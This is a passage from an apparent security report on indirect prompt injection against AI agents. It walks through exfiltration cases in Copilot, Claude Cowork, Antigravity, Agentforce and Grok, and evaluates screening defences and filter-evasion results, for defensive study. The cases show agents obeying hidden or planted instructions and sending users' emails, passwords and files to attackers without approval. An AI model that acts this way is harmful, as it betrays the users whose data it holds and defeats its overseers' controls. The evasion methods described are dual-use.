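The race condition alone would not have leaked anything to an outsider, because the content security policy still blocked the attacker's server. But the policy permitted `*.bing.com`, and Bing has a search for similar pictures in which its server fetches a picture from an address the user supplies. The researchers had Copilot find an email, put its subject line into an address on their own server, and pass that address to Bing. Subject lines often contain login codes, so even this small leak can let an attacker take over an account.

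SearchLeak used Bing just as EchoLeak had used Teams, and the same `*.bing.com` entry appears in the list that Ravia had published a year earlier. A reader of that report could have found the Bing route by checking which other permitted servers fetch addresses on request.

CoSnitch also affected Copilot Personal. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026 (Varonis, *CoSnitch*, 2026). A pre-filled prompt normally waits for the user to press Enter. The researchers asked Copilot why such a prompt could not run on its own, then followed up on each explanation. In one answer, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that it described as disabled. When they added the setting to a link, the prompt ran as soon as the page opened.

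The prompt could then make Copilot search a Gmail account the user had connected. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. To get data out, the prompt told Copilot to add the data to the address of a page on the researchers' server and summarise that page. Copilot's page-fetching tool then sent the data to the server when it requested the page. The attack needed no permitted domain, since the tool would open unfamiliar sites. OpenAI's public-index rule would have stopped this request, because no crawler could have recorded an address containing the victim's password.

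Reprompt had sent data out by the same route. Varonis reported CoSnitch a month before Microsoft released the Reprompt patch, so CoSnitch is a poor test of that patch. It does show that Microsoft left open a known route for taking data out of Copilot Personal for much of 2026. Varonis saw no evidence of real attacks. Like Aim Security, Varonis sells protection for AI products, but Microsoft's patches confirm the basic findings.

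### Other companies' lists

Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own domain. Claude can run code in a sealed-off environment that can connect to only a few domains. In October 2025 Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reported that the first domain on the default list was api.anthropic.com, which software uses to reach Anthropic's services, including file storage. An attacker's document could give Claude the key to the attacker's own Anthropic account and tell it to upload the user's data to that account.

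This channel can send out far more data at once than the ones in ChatGPT. Rehberger put the limit at 30 megabytes per upload. Sending that much by choosing among 36 fixed addresses would take about 46 million requests.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, but said five days later that it should not have. The vulnerability was still unfixed in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same theft. The user gives Cowork a Word file with invisible instructions, and Cowork uploads a confidential loan document to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

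Google's Antigravity, a program for writing code with AI agents, includes a browser that the agents can control. A default list limits which sites the browser may open. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* found that the list included webhook.site, a public service where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. Developers use such services to test software, which may be why Google included it. When PromptArmor hid instructions in an online programming guide, the agent collected passwords and code from the user's project, added them to a webhook.site address and opened it.

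Google shows new users a warning about data theft, and PromptArmor did not report the attack privately because Google already knew of the risk. Willison (2025) notes that Google listed such leaks as "known issues" that it was working to fix. Seven months later, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another leak from Antigravity, through the images displayed in its chat.

In the Salesforce case, known as ForcedLeak, the trusted domain's registration had expired. Agentforce is an AI agent that works with a company's customer records, and strangers can add text to those records by filling in a contact form on the company's website. The security company Noma put instructions in such a form that made Agentforce show an image whose URL contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce's content security policy still permitted the expired domain, so the researchers registered it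 themselves (Willison, 2025).

Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, quotes Noma as saying that the theft "would have been impossible" without this lapse. Salesforce took the domain back. It also stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses it does not trust, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025).

### What a domain name can't tell

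A domain name identifies who runs a server, but whether data leaks depends on who can use the server and who can read what arrives there. Microsoft runs Teams and Bing, but a stranger could make either one fetch a web address. Anthropic runs its file store, but each customer can read their own part of it. ForcedLeak adds that a domain name may no longer identify even who runs the server if the owner forgets to renew it.

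The mistake is easy to make because developers who add a server to an image policy are usually thinking about what it will send back. Pictures from Bing are harmless to display, but every request also sends information out, and hardly anyone would study a search engine's functions to find out where that information might go next.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the Cowork case led the company to treat each domain on its list as a "capability grant" instead of a safe destination, as it had before. Each entry lets the agent, and anyone who misleads it, use every function on that domain.

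### Narrower lists

One could reply that these lists failed because they were too broad, and that a narrower entry could name an exact address or tie access to the user's own account. The table also includes Superhuman AI, an email assistant that leaked dozens of messages in January 2026 (Willison, 2026). The leak happened because the assistant's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, where Google Forms will store data sent in a web address.

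| Product | Permitted domain | What a stranger could do there | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | google.com, all servers | Run a program that saves requests | Permit only servers that supply Bard's images |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | teams.microsoft.com, all servers | Have Teams fetch any address | Permit only Teams image files |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | bing.com, all servers | Have Bing fetch any address | Permit only Bing image files |
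| Superhuman AI | docs.google.com | Collect form entries | Exclude Google Forms |
| Claude Cowork | api.anthropic.com | Store files in their own account | Permit only the user's session |
| Antigravity | webhook.site | Read requests | Remove the entry |
| Agentforce | A lapsed Salesforce domain | Register it | Remove the entry |

A narrower rule would have closed each hole in the table. Anthropic has adopted the one for Cowork, which Rehberger proposed in his first report. A checkpoint inside Cowork's sealed environment now forwards a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the key issued for that session, so an upload with the attacker's key fails. The checkpoint also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses, the trick that Teams and Bing allowed.

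The other rules are possible repairs, and the vendors may not have chosen them. Reddy and Gujral similarly recommend that Copilot allow no wildcards and load outside images only through a server that the company controls and that accepts only addresses the company has approved. They expect this to stop EchoLeak but did not test it.

Lists of trusted domains do offer some protection. Copilot's policy blocked the direct form of EchoLeak, so the researchers had to do what Ravia calls "tedious digging". In Edge, the image policy held. A team can also check 29 entries one by one, but not every way of wording an email.

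Even a short list of trusted domains takes a lot of work to check properly. Bing, for example, has many functions, and its developers may add another without knowing that Copilot's policy depends on which requests Bing accepts from outsiders. Listing exact addresses helps only partly, because a content security policy can specify a path but ignores the parameters after it. If a permitted path accepts another address as a parameter, data can still leave through it.

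Tying access to an account also requires a checkpoint that can identify whose session it is. Anthropic put its checkpoint on the user's side because requests from Cowork look the same on its servers as requests from any other customer.

A short list of trusted domains is practical for an assistant that needs company files and a few kinds of image. It doesn't suit an agent that has to browse the open web, which is partly why OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites for ChatGPT. A list of destinations also doesn't help when the damage stays inside the product. With CoSnitch, a web page could plant an instruction in Copilot's memory that survived a password change and affected later answers. In one demonstration, the instruction made Copilot describe a known security flaw as no risk.

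### Microsoft's layered defence

Microsoft explained its approach in July 2025, the month after EchoLeak became public. It doesn't expect to block every injection, but says it designs its products so that a successful one won't harm customers. Its first defenses are standing instructions to the model to distrust outside text and a technique that marks this text so the model can recognize it. A classifier called Prompt Shields then looks for attacks. Microsoft describes all of these defenses as probabilistic, so it plans for failures like the bypass of its classifier in EchoLeak.

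The next layer limits what Copilot can read. A company can label sensitive files and set a policy that keeps Copilot from summarising them. Labels would have kept some files out of the EchoLeak attacker's reach, but the leak itself would still have worked. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added an option to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations. This addresses the cause more directly, but Copilot then can't use a supplier's message to answer a question about the supplier.

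Microsoft also blocks known ways of moving data out, and gives its response to Rehberger's image leak as an example. It says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class. EchoLeak had shown that a permitted Microsoft server would fetch an attacker's address. A year later, SearchLeak got another permitted Microsoft server to do the same in the same product, under an entry that had been on the list all along. Microsoft may have looked for variants and missed this one, but the class was still open. Microsoft lists longer-term research into methods that track where each piece of data came from, which would not depend on anyone spotting the next such server.

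Where the other layers of defense are not enough, Microsoft asks the user to approve the action. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Approval probably works best when people would read the text anyway. Frequent requests can lead users to click through without reading, as OpenAI's link warnings can. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of its requests.

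## Cleaning and screening text before the model reads it

Link rules and approval requests take effect only after the model has read the attacker's text. Screening is meant to catch that text beforehand. Software can remove the parts a human reader would not see, mark outside text as untrusted, rewrite it, or pass it to a smaller model that looks for attacks.

Screening is difficult because ordinary documents are full of instructions. An assistant that summarises email has to report that a colleague wants the slides by Friday, so the software can't delete every instruction. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, points out that injection can even happen by accident, when a model acts on an instruction meant for a human reader.

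### Removing text that readers can't see

A web page mixes text with markup, which controls how the page looks. An author can use markup to hide text by making it white on a white background, shrinking it to nothing or moving it off the screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also includes characters with no visible shape. The model still receives the hidden text and invisible characters as tokens, even though a person viewing the page can't see them.

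A cleaning program can remove markup, comments, invisible characters and any text whose colour matches its background, but some invisible material is useful and has to be kept. An agent needs the addresses behind links and the table structure that shows which price belongs to which product. Blind users rely on image descriptions that don't appear on the visible page. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart, and some emoji need another to join their parts.

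The order of the cleaning steps also matters. If the program strips the markup first, the hidden passage becomes ordinary text, and the model can no longer tell that it was hidden from readers. Khodayari and colleagues misled small open models with pages whose markup had been stripped.

Removing hidden text, if done properly, is a good defense against that one disguise, whatever the text says and whatever language it is in. It would have removed the extra problem from Howard's algebra quiz and the invisible instructions from the Word file that misled Claude Cowork.

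But attackers don't have to hide their instructions. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* counts 22 techniques that attackers used on live websites to build and place their injections. According to a summary by the security site HEAL Security, the most common delivery method was visible plain text, typically in a page footer, which made up 37.8% of cases. Text inside HTML attributes, which browsers don't display, made up 19.8%, and text made invisible by the page's styling made up 16.9%. Few people read footers, but a filter that removed all hidden text would apparently still have left more than a third of these injections in place.

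Suppose a supplier's email says, in normal black type, that payments should now go to a different bank account. A cleaning program finds nothing to strip. To remove the sentence, the program would have to determine what it means and whether it is true.

### Marking outside text as untrusted

Microsoft's marking technique, spotlighting, removes nothing. It changes the look of outside text so that the model can tell where it begins and ends, and the developer's instructions tell the model not to obey anything that looks that way. Hines and colleagues describe three versions:

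- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character, so the mark runs all the way through.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

The test used 1,000 documents, each containing a simple injected instruction to answer with a single keyword. Delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably harm the model's ordinary work, but encoding did because GPT-3.5 made mistakes in decoding. The paper therefore recommends encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

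Spotlighting appears much less effective in later tests. In one test with GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate only from 58% to 42%. That test used delimiters, the version Hines and colleagues had advised against, partly because an attacker who learns the symbol can insert it too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well datamarking works.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a better reason for doubt. It describes a version that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. The marker worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model, and less by teaching the model which text to distrust. The paper predicts that this version will work poorly against attacks in some languages. By the same logic, it should do little against an injection that contains no trigger phrase.

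### Rewriting it

A language model can also produce a clean copy of the text. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) place two such models, which they call firewalls, between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes private details from what the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns to remove injected instructions. It also sees the user's request, because it has to keep every fact the request might depend on.

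The main test was AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks in simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts while reading data that contains injections. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 57.7% of cases without a defence and in none with the Sanitizer. With the Sanitizer, the agent completed fewer tasks when there was no attack (74%, down from 83%) but more when under attack (69%, up from 50%). On a second benchmark, tau-bench, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 56% to zero.

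These are excellent results, and the paper itself explains why one should not rely on them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmarks mostly use crude attacks with fixed tags and phrases, which a language model recognises easily. They also found errors in the scoring:

- AgentDojo sometimes overwrites information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Correcting this and some overly strict checks raised GPT-4o's completion rate under attack from 61% to 72%.
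- Agent Security Bench hands the agent an attacker's tools whether or not the agent chose them, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

The second error makes defences look worse than they are. The Sanitizer scored 16.3% on Agent Security Bench, and the paper attributes the remainder to attack tools whose output looks harmless.

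The researchers then attacked their own defence, the Sanitizer, in AgentDojo's Slack setting. Standard attacks all failed, but injections disguised as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that knew about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds raised the total to 30%. Attack success against a rival screening method, which also relied on a language model, rose from 8% to 75.5%. The Sanitizer is clearly the better of the two, but its 0% covered only the benchmark's standard attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024) had warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any one attack.

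### Classifying it

A classifier is a small model that takes less compute to run. It learns from examples of attacks and harmless text, then scores each new passage by how closely it resembles the attacks. If the score is too high, the software deletes the passage or blocks the document. The classifier must leave harmless text alone even when that text uses the same words as an attack. It may also miss an attack that looks different from its training examples, as Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email.

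Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested what happens when an attacker revises the text. They took AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings and paired 57 user requests with various attackers' goals, which gave 389 cases. For each goal, the test ran as follows:

1. The software planted existing injections in the data and recorded how often each one worked against the defended agent.
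2. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw these success counts and guessed why some texts had done better than others.
3. It wrote one new injection, and the software tried it.
4. After six rounds, the software kept the most successful text.

The attacker, Gemini, had no information about whether the agent used a defence or which one, and no access to the agent's reasoning or the classifier's scores. In their study of twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues assumed a far stronger attacker with full knowledge of each defence.

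The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are classifiers that delete suspicious sentences. DataFilter is a language model that rewrites the text, much as the Sanitizer does.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, fixed text | Attack success, adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
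| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. The adapted texts were better at getting past filters rather than more persuasive, since they did slightly worse than the fixed text when there was no defence. The search for them also took little compute. It reached a 26% success rate with two rounds instead of six, and the same rate with a smaller model in place of Gemini.

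The filters still helped. PIGuard roughly halved the success of the adapted attacks, from 52.4% to 28%. When Ma and colleagues told Gemini why each attempt had failed and showed it the classifier's scores, success fell to 23.4%, because Gemini concentrated on getting past the filter and produced texts that were worse at steering the agent.

However, PIGuard also cut the share of completed tasks by about a third even when there was no attack. In the travel setting, where agents have to read long hotel reviews, they completed between 5% and 25% of tasks with PIGuard, depending on the model. Short bank records mostly passed through intact.

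On a more resistant model, the same filter adds too little protection to justify the loss in completed tasks. Adapted attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 1.8% of cases without a defence, so most of its safety came from the model itself. PIGuard lowered that rate to 0.8%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 70% to 47%.

The adaptive figures matter more when an attacker can practise. Anyone can subscribe to a public assistant and try one text after another. A company's private agent gives an outsider much less feedback, and failed attempts may show up in its logs. Most injections on the public web are still crude, so a filter that stops fixed texts would probably stop many of them.

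### Tasks that leave the decision to the text

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user requests by how much they left open. Some gave both the action and its details, such as a transfer of a stated sum to a stated account. Others named the action but left the details to a document, such as a request to pay a bill. In the third group, which they call action-open, the user told the agent to do whatever a document said.

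Adapted attacks on action-open requests succeeded against PIGuard in 64% of cases in the paper's first version and 54% in a revision. The revision lists only 24 such cases, built from four user requests. Even if those cases were independent, a 54% result would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%.

Its direction is better supported. With no defence, adapted attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking setting succeeded in 67% of action-open cases, 23% of cases where only the details were open, and 14% of fully specified cases. A second benchmark, AgentDyn, showed the same pattern in its coding and shopping tasks. The pattern did not appear in AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, where more than 66% of attacks of every kind succeeded against GPT-4o-mini without a defence. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent read much the same material in those tasks whatever the user had asked.

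One of their examples shows why filters have trouble with open requests. A user asks the agent to pay a bill. In the fixed attack, the bill contains text addressed to the AI, and PIGuard deletes that text. In the adapted attack, the bill looks like an ordinary bill, with an amount, a date and a payee, but the payee is the attacker. PIGuard passes it on unchanged, and the agent pays.

Bills have to say whom to pay, so a filter that deleted payment details would make every genuine bill useless. A more sophisticated filter wouldn't help either if it saw only the bill, because the same words could come from an honest supplier or a thief. It would have to treat both bills the same way, so it would be wrong about one of them. To do better, the software needs information from elsewhere, such as the account the company paid last time.

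The example follows AgentDojo in overwriting the original document, so the agent never saw a genuine payee that it could have chosen instead. This flaw makes the test easier for the attacker, but the test is still realistic for a fraudulent invoice, because the thief writes the entire document.

Open requests are common. In the three AgentDojo settings, 40 of the 57 requests left either the action or its details to outside text, though only four left the action itself. Wang and colleagues give examples such as following a project's configuration file or choosing between two actions based on a yes or no in a document. They built a benchmark of five kinds of task in which the agent must rely on what it finds, and tested eight defences on it. Many defences had looked effective on older benchmarks because they kept outside text from influencing the agent at all, which works only when the user's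 request already contains everything the agent needs.

### Filters weaker than the model

Screening every document with a model as large as the assistant would be slow and expensive, so most filters are much smaller. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that this difference in computing power can make reliable filtering impossible. They study requests that make a model produce harmful output, but the argument applies to any text that is filtered before it reaches a model.

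The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that take little time to make but a long time to solve, however many computers work on them. In the best-known design, the solver must compute r^(2^t) modulo n, where n is the product of two large secret primes. This means squaring t times, starting from r, and each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker can take a shortcut because they know the primes. If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs about three thousand multiplications.

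The attack in the proof then works like this:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. To anyone without time to solve the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random digits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose between possible next words. The attacker has one write an innocent prompt but supplies the digits from step 1 in place of the random numbers.
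3. The target model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
4. The filter, which has to finish much sooner, sees an ordinary prompt.

If a fast filter could tell such prompts from innocent ones, it could also tell the puzzle from random digits without solving it, which contradicts the assumption. So for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and an attacker whose prompts no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The theorem covers only filters that let innocent prompts through, because a filter that rejects everything would stop every attack.

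A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, as the Sanitizer rewrites tool output. It relies on watermarks, hidden patterns in a text's choice of words. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a harmful instruction can survive it in the same way. The theorem doesn't rule out a defense that rewrites text heavily enough to destroy the watermark, but such rewriting might also damage the text's meaning.

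These theorems show that some models defeat every fast filter. However, the researchers designed the model in the proof to look for puzzles and obey what it finds, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof does not show that ChatGPT or Claude reads instructions out of the word choices in an innocent paragraph. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, including ones whose internals nobody outside the company that built them has seen. That is a fair argument when a regulator imposes the filter, but it is weaker when a company builds a filter for its own model and can study both.

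The first theorem also does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that this raises the questions of how to make the filter trustworthy and why anyone would still use the untrusted model. For injected instructions, a reasonable answer is that the filter can be a second copy of the same model with no access to tools or private data, so an attacker gains less by misleading it, though it would still face the problem of the bill.

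They prove a separate result about filters on a model's output, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. This result concerns harm that is hard to recognise, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The paper's conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals" is therefore too broad as a guide to practice. The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every model and every kind of harm, but a filter can still be useful without that guarantee.

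A much simpler attack exploited the gap between filter and model in Grok, xAI's assistant. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok decoded scrambled instructions while summarising a web page, followed them, and sent personal data to the attacker. The researchers believe that safety filters miss such text because they check it without decoding it. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) adds that xAI had known about the attack since June and that it still worked on 20 August.

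No time-lock puzzle protected those instructions, so a filter could have decoded them too if its developers had thought of it. They could add that step now, but a capable model can read many codes, and an attacker can use any that the filter can't decode. Blocking everything that looks encoded would be simpler, but it would also block some harmless material, since programmers routinely store images and other data in encoded form.

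### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when a filter treats harmless text as an attack. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Khodayari and colleagues found eight injected pages per million on the web. In a million pages, a hypothetical filter that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages would catch all or nearly all of the eight injections. It would also flag about 10,000 clean pages, so only about one alarm in 1,300 would be real.

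The share of alarms that are real is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of texts with an injection, r is the share of injections that the filter catches, and f is the share of clean texts that it wrongly flags. The next table keeps r at 99% and varies p and f. Nobody knows how common injections are in company mail, so the last column assumes 100 per million, about twelve times the rate on the web.

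| Clean texts wrongly flagged | False alarms per million texts | Real alarms at 8 injections per million | Real alarms at 100 injections per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 2 |

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a filter screens text at scale. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month for injections. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce two to three million false alarms a month.

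Test results can hide a filter's false alarms. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer caught 99.53% of attacks in their test and raised no false alarms. But a test without false alarms only puts an upper limit on their rate, and that limit depends on the size of the test. If a filter makes no mistakes on 1,000 clean documents, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Being fairly sure that the rate is below eight in a million would take about 375,000 clean documents without a mistake. The Sanitizer also repeatedly lowered performance on nine tasks with no attack under way. In two of them it deleted something the agent needed, and the agent's own mistakes explained the other seven.

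Filters that judge each sentence separately have more chances to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly deletes 1% of harmless sentences, a clean page of 100 sentences loses one on average. This helps explain why PIGuard did so much damage to tasks with long hotel reviews.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the filter less strict, but it will then miss more attacks. The right setting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent comparing hotels can usually do without one review, or find another. In someone's mailbox, the filter may delete a sentence saying that the hospital has moved their appointment, and the assistant can't tell them that anything is missing because it never saw the sentence.

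## Spam filtering: an arms race that defenders mostly contained

Mail providers have spent more than twenty years balancing missed attacks against legitimate mail wrongly blocked, and most now do it well. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Spammers found ways around almost every filter in that time, but filtering still works, so blocking does not always fail against people who adapt.

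### Server lists and keyword rules

A computer that delivers mail connects from a numeric internet address. The receiving server can check that address against a blocklist of known spam sources and, if it is listed, refuse the connection without reading the message. This works as long as spammers keep sending from the same machines.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) describes how spammers responded to blocklists by moving to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and to webmail accounts and hijacked blocks of addresses. A blocklist can't include a home computer that somebody took over this morning, and blocking a large webmail service would also block its honest customers.

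Other filters looked at the text. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) recalls spending about six months writing rules that searched for typical features of spam. The word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. Spammers could also respell words, as in "vi@gra".

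### How Graham's filter combined words

Graham then gave a program about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and it calculated for each word the probability that a message containing it was spam. The method, naive Bayes, already existed, and Graham told Haskins he had only found a variant that worked well and was easy to build.

For each new message, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

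P = (p1 × p2 × …) / (p1 × p2 × … + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …)

Naive Bayes filtering is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, although words such as "money" and "back" often occur together. Graham's filter blocked a message if its calculated probability of being spam was above 0.9.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, since a word with spam probability p multiplies the odds of spam by p / (1 − p). In Graham's mail, "madam" and "promotion" each had a probability of 0.99, so each multiplied the odds by 99. "Shortest" and "mandatory" each had a probability of 0.047, so each divided the odds by about 20. "Standardization" (0.073) and "sorry" (0.082) divided them by about 13 and 11. The table starts with a message that contains only the two suspicious words and adds the innocent ones one at a time.

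| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion | 9,801 to 1 | 99.99% |
| + shortest | 486 to 1 | 99.8% |
| + mandatory | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| + standardization | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| + sorry | 0.17 to 1 | 15% |

Three innocent words are enough to get the message past the filter with its sales pitch intact. All six words come from a real spam message that Graham analysed. The filter counted nine other words in that message and only just caught it, with a total of 0.9027.

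Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Those figures are for one person's mail, which is how he thought the method should be used. The name of the programming language Lisp appeared often in his legitimate mail and never in his spam, and a spammer writing to millions of people would not know that. One spam message got through because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's name.

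### Padding with innocent words

Large mail services also train filters on many users' combined mail, which makes the innocent words easier to guess. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them as padding. Common English words worked, but it took roughly 900 to 1,900 of them to get past the naive Bayes filter. This fits Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), which describes padding with random or common words as ineffective. Words frequent in news articles but rare in spam did much better, and 112 were enough.

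A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked could get through with even fewer added words. Lowd and Meek started from a message that the filter only just classified as spam, then added one word at a time to see which words made the filter accept it. With about 3,000 tests, they needed 59 added words. With about 62,000 tests, which also ranked the words by strength, they needed 29. A more accurate type of filter, called maximum entropy, could be evaded with nine words after about 69,000 tests, because it gave some words very large weights.

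Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. When spammers used the padding found with the larger number of tests, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam. After retraining on padded messages, the filter blocked slightly more than it had before the attack. But the new spam used the same word lists as the messages in the retraining set, so the result depends on retraining the filter faster than spammers can find new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that this is possible.

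Spammers can also put the sales pitch in an image, where a filter that only counts words can't read it. Levchenko and colleagues describe a message from October 2010 whose body showed pills and their prices in a picture. Such a message still has a subject line, a link and technical headers, and Graham's filter counted words in the headers from the start.

Scammers still use padding. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Harmless looking Google links may now host a sprawling phishing operation* that scammers with a network of 12,704 servers copied text from the *New York Times* to fool security scanners. Lowd and Meek had warned that spammers could replace lists of innocent words with ordinary paragraphs from the internet.

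### A game without a final move

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game. In its main example, the spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses one for each added word, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The filter gains one point for each correct decision, loses one for each missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message.

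They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the 10-point penalty, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages. Once the spammer added the best words for evading detection, the filter missed all 481.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this disguise. When a message looks legitimate, the filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer could have turned into it with the least effort, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This makes a message suspicious if it barely passes because of a few words strongly associated with legitimate mail. The new filter missed 93 of the padded messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

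These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, and it never stabilized. Words that the spammer used as padding came to look suspicious, so the spammer switched to others, and eventually the old words looked innocent again. The filter designed to account for disguised spam still beat the ordinary one in every round. A defender can do well in such a game, but somebody has to keep updating the filter.

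### What sender authentication proves

Email originally let senders write any address they liked in the "From" line. Three standards now let the receiving server check the domain, which is the part after the @ sign:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiver compares the connecting server with this list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.
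- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. It also lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A message that passes DMARC came from a system authorised to send mail for the domain in its From address. This prevents a stranger from using a bank's exact domain if the bank has set up the standards properly, but it does not show that the sender is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and set up all three standards for it, and a thief who breaks into an employee's account can send mail that passes every check.

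Attackers can also send mail through a trusted service. KnowBe4's *Bypassing the Gatekeepers* describes a phishing campaign that used six Google services to get past email filters. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), a September 2026 test of 11 email security products, likewise lists "authenticated or plausible sender infrastructure" among the reasons recent phishing was hard to block.

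Authentication still helps filters. If strangers can't forge a domain, a provider can judge the domain by its record and hold its owner responsible for the mail it sends. Touil (2026) reports in *Mailgun Adds Alerts at Google's 0.3% Spam Rate Limit* that Google expects senders to keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Providers still use lists of IP addresses too. In the same week, Touil's site, SMTPedia, reported that the blocklist publisher Spamhaus had listed about 150,000 hijacked addresses.

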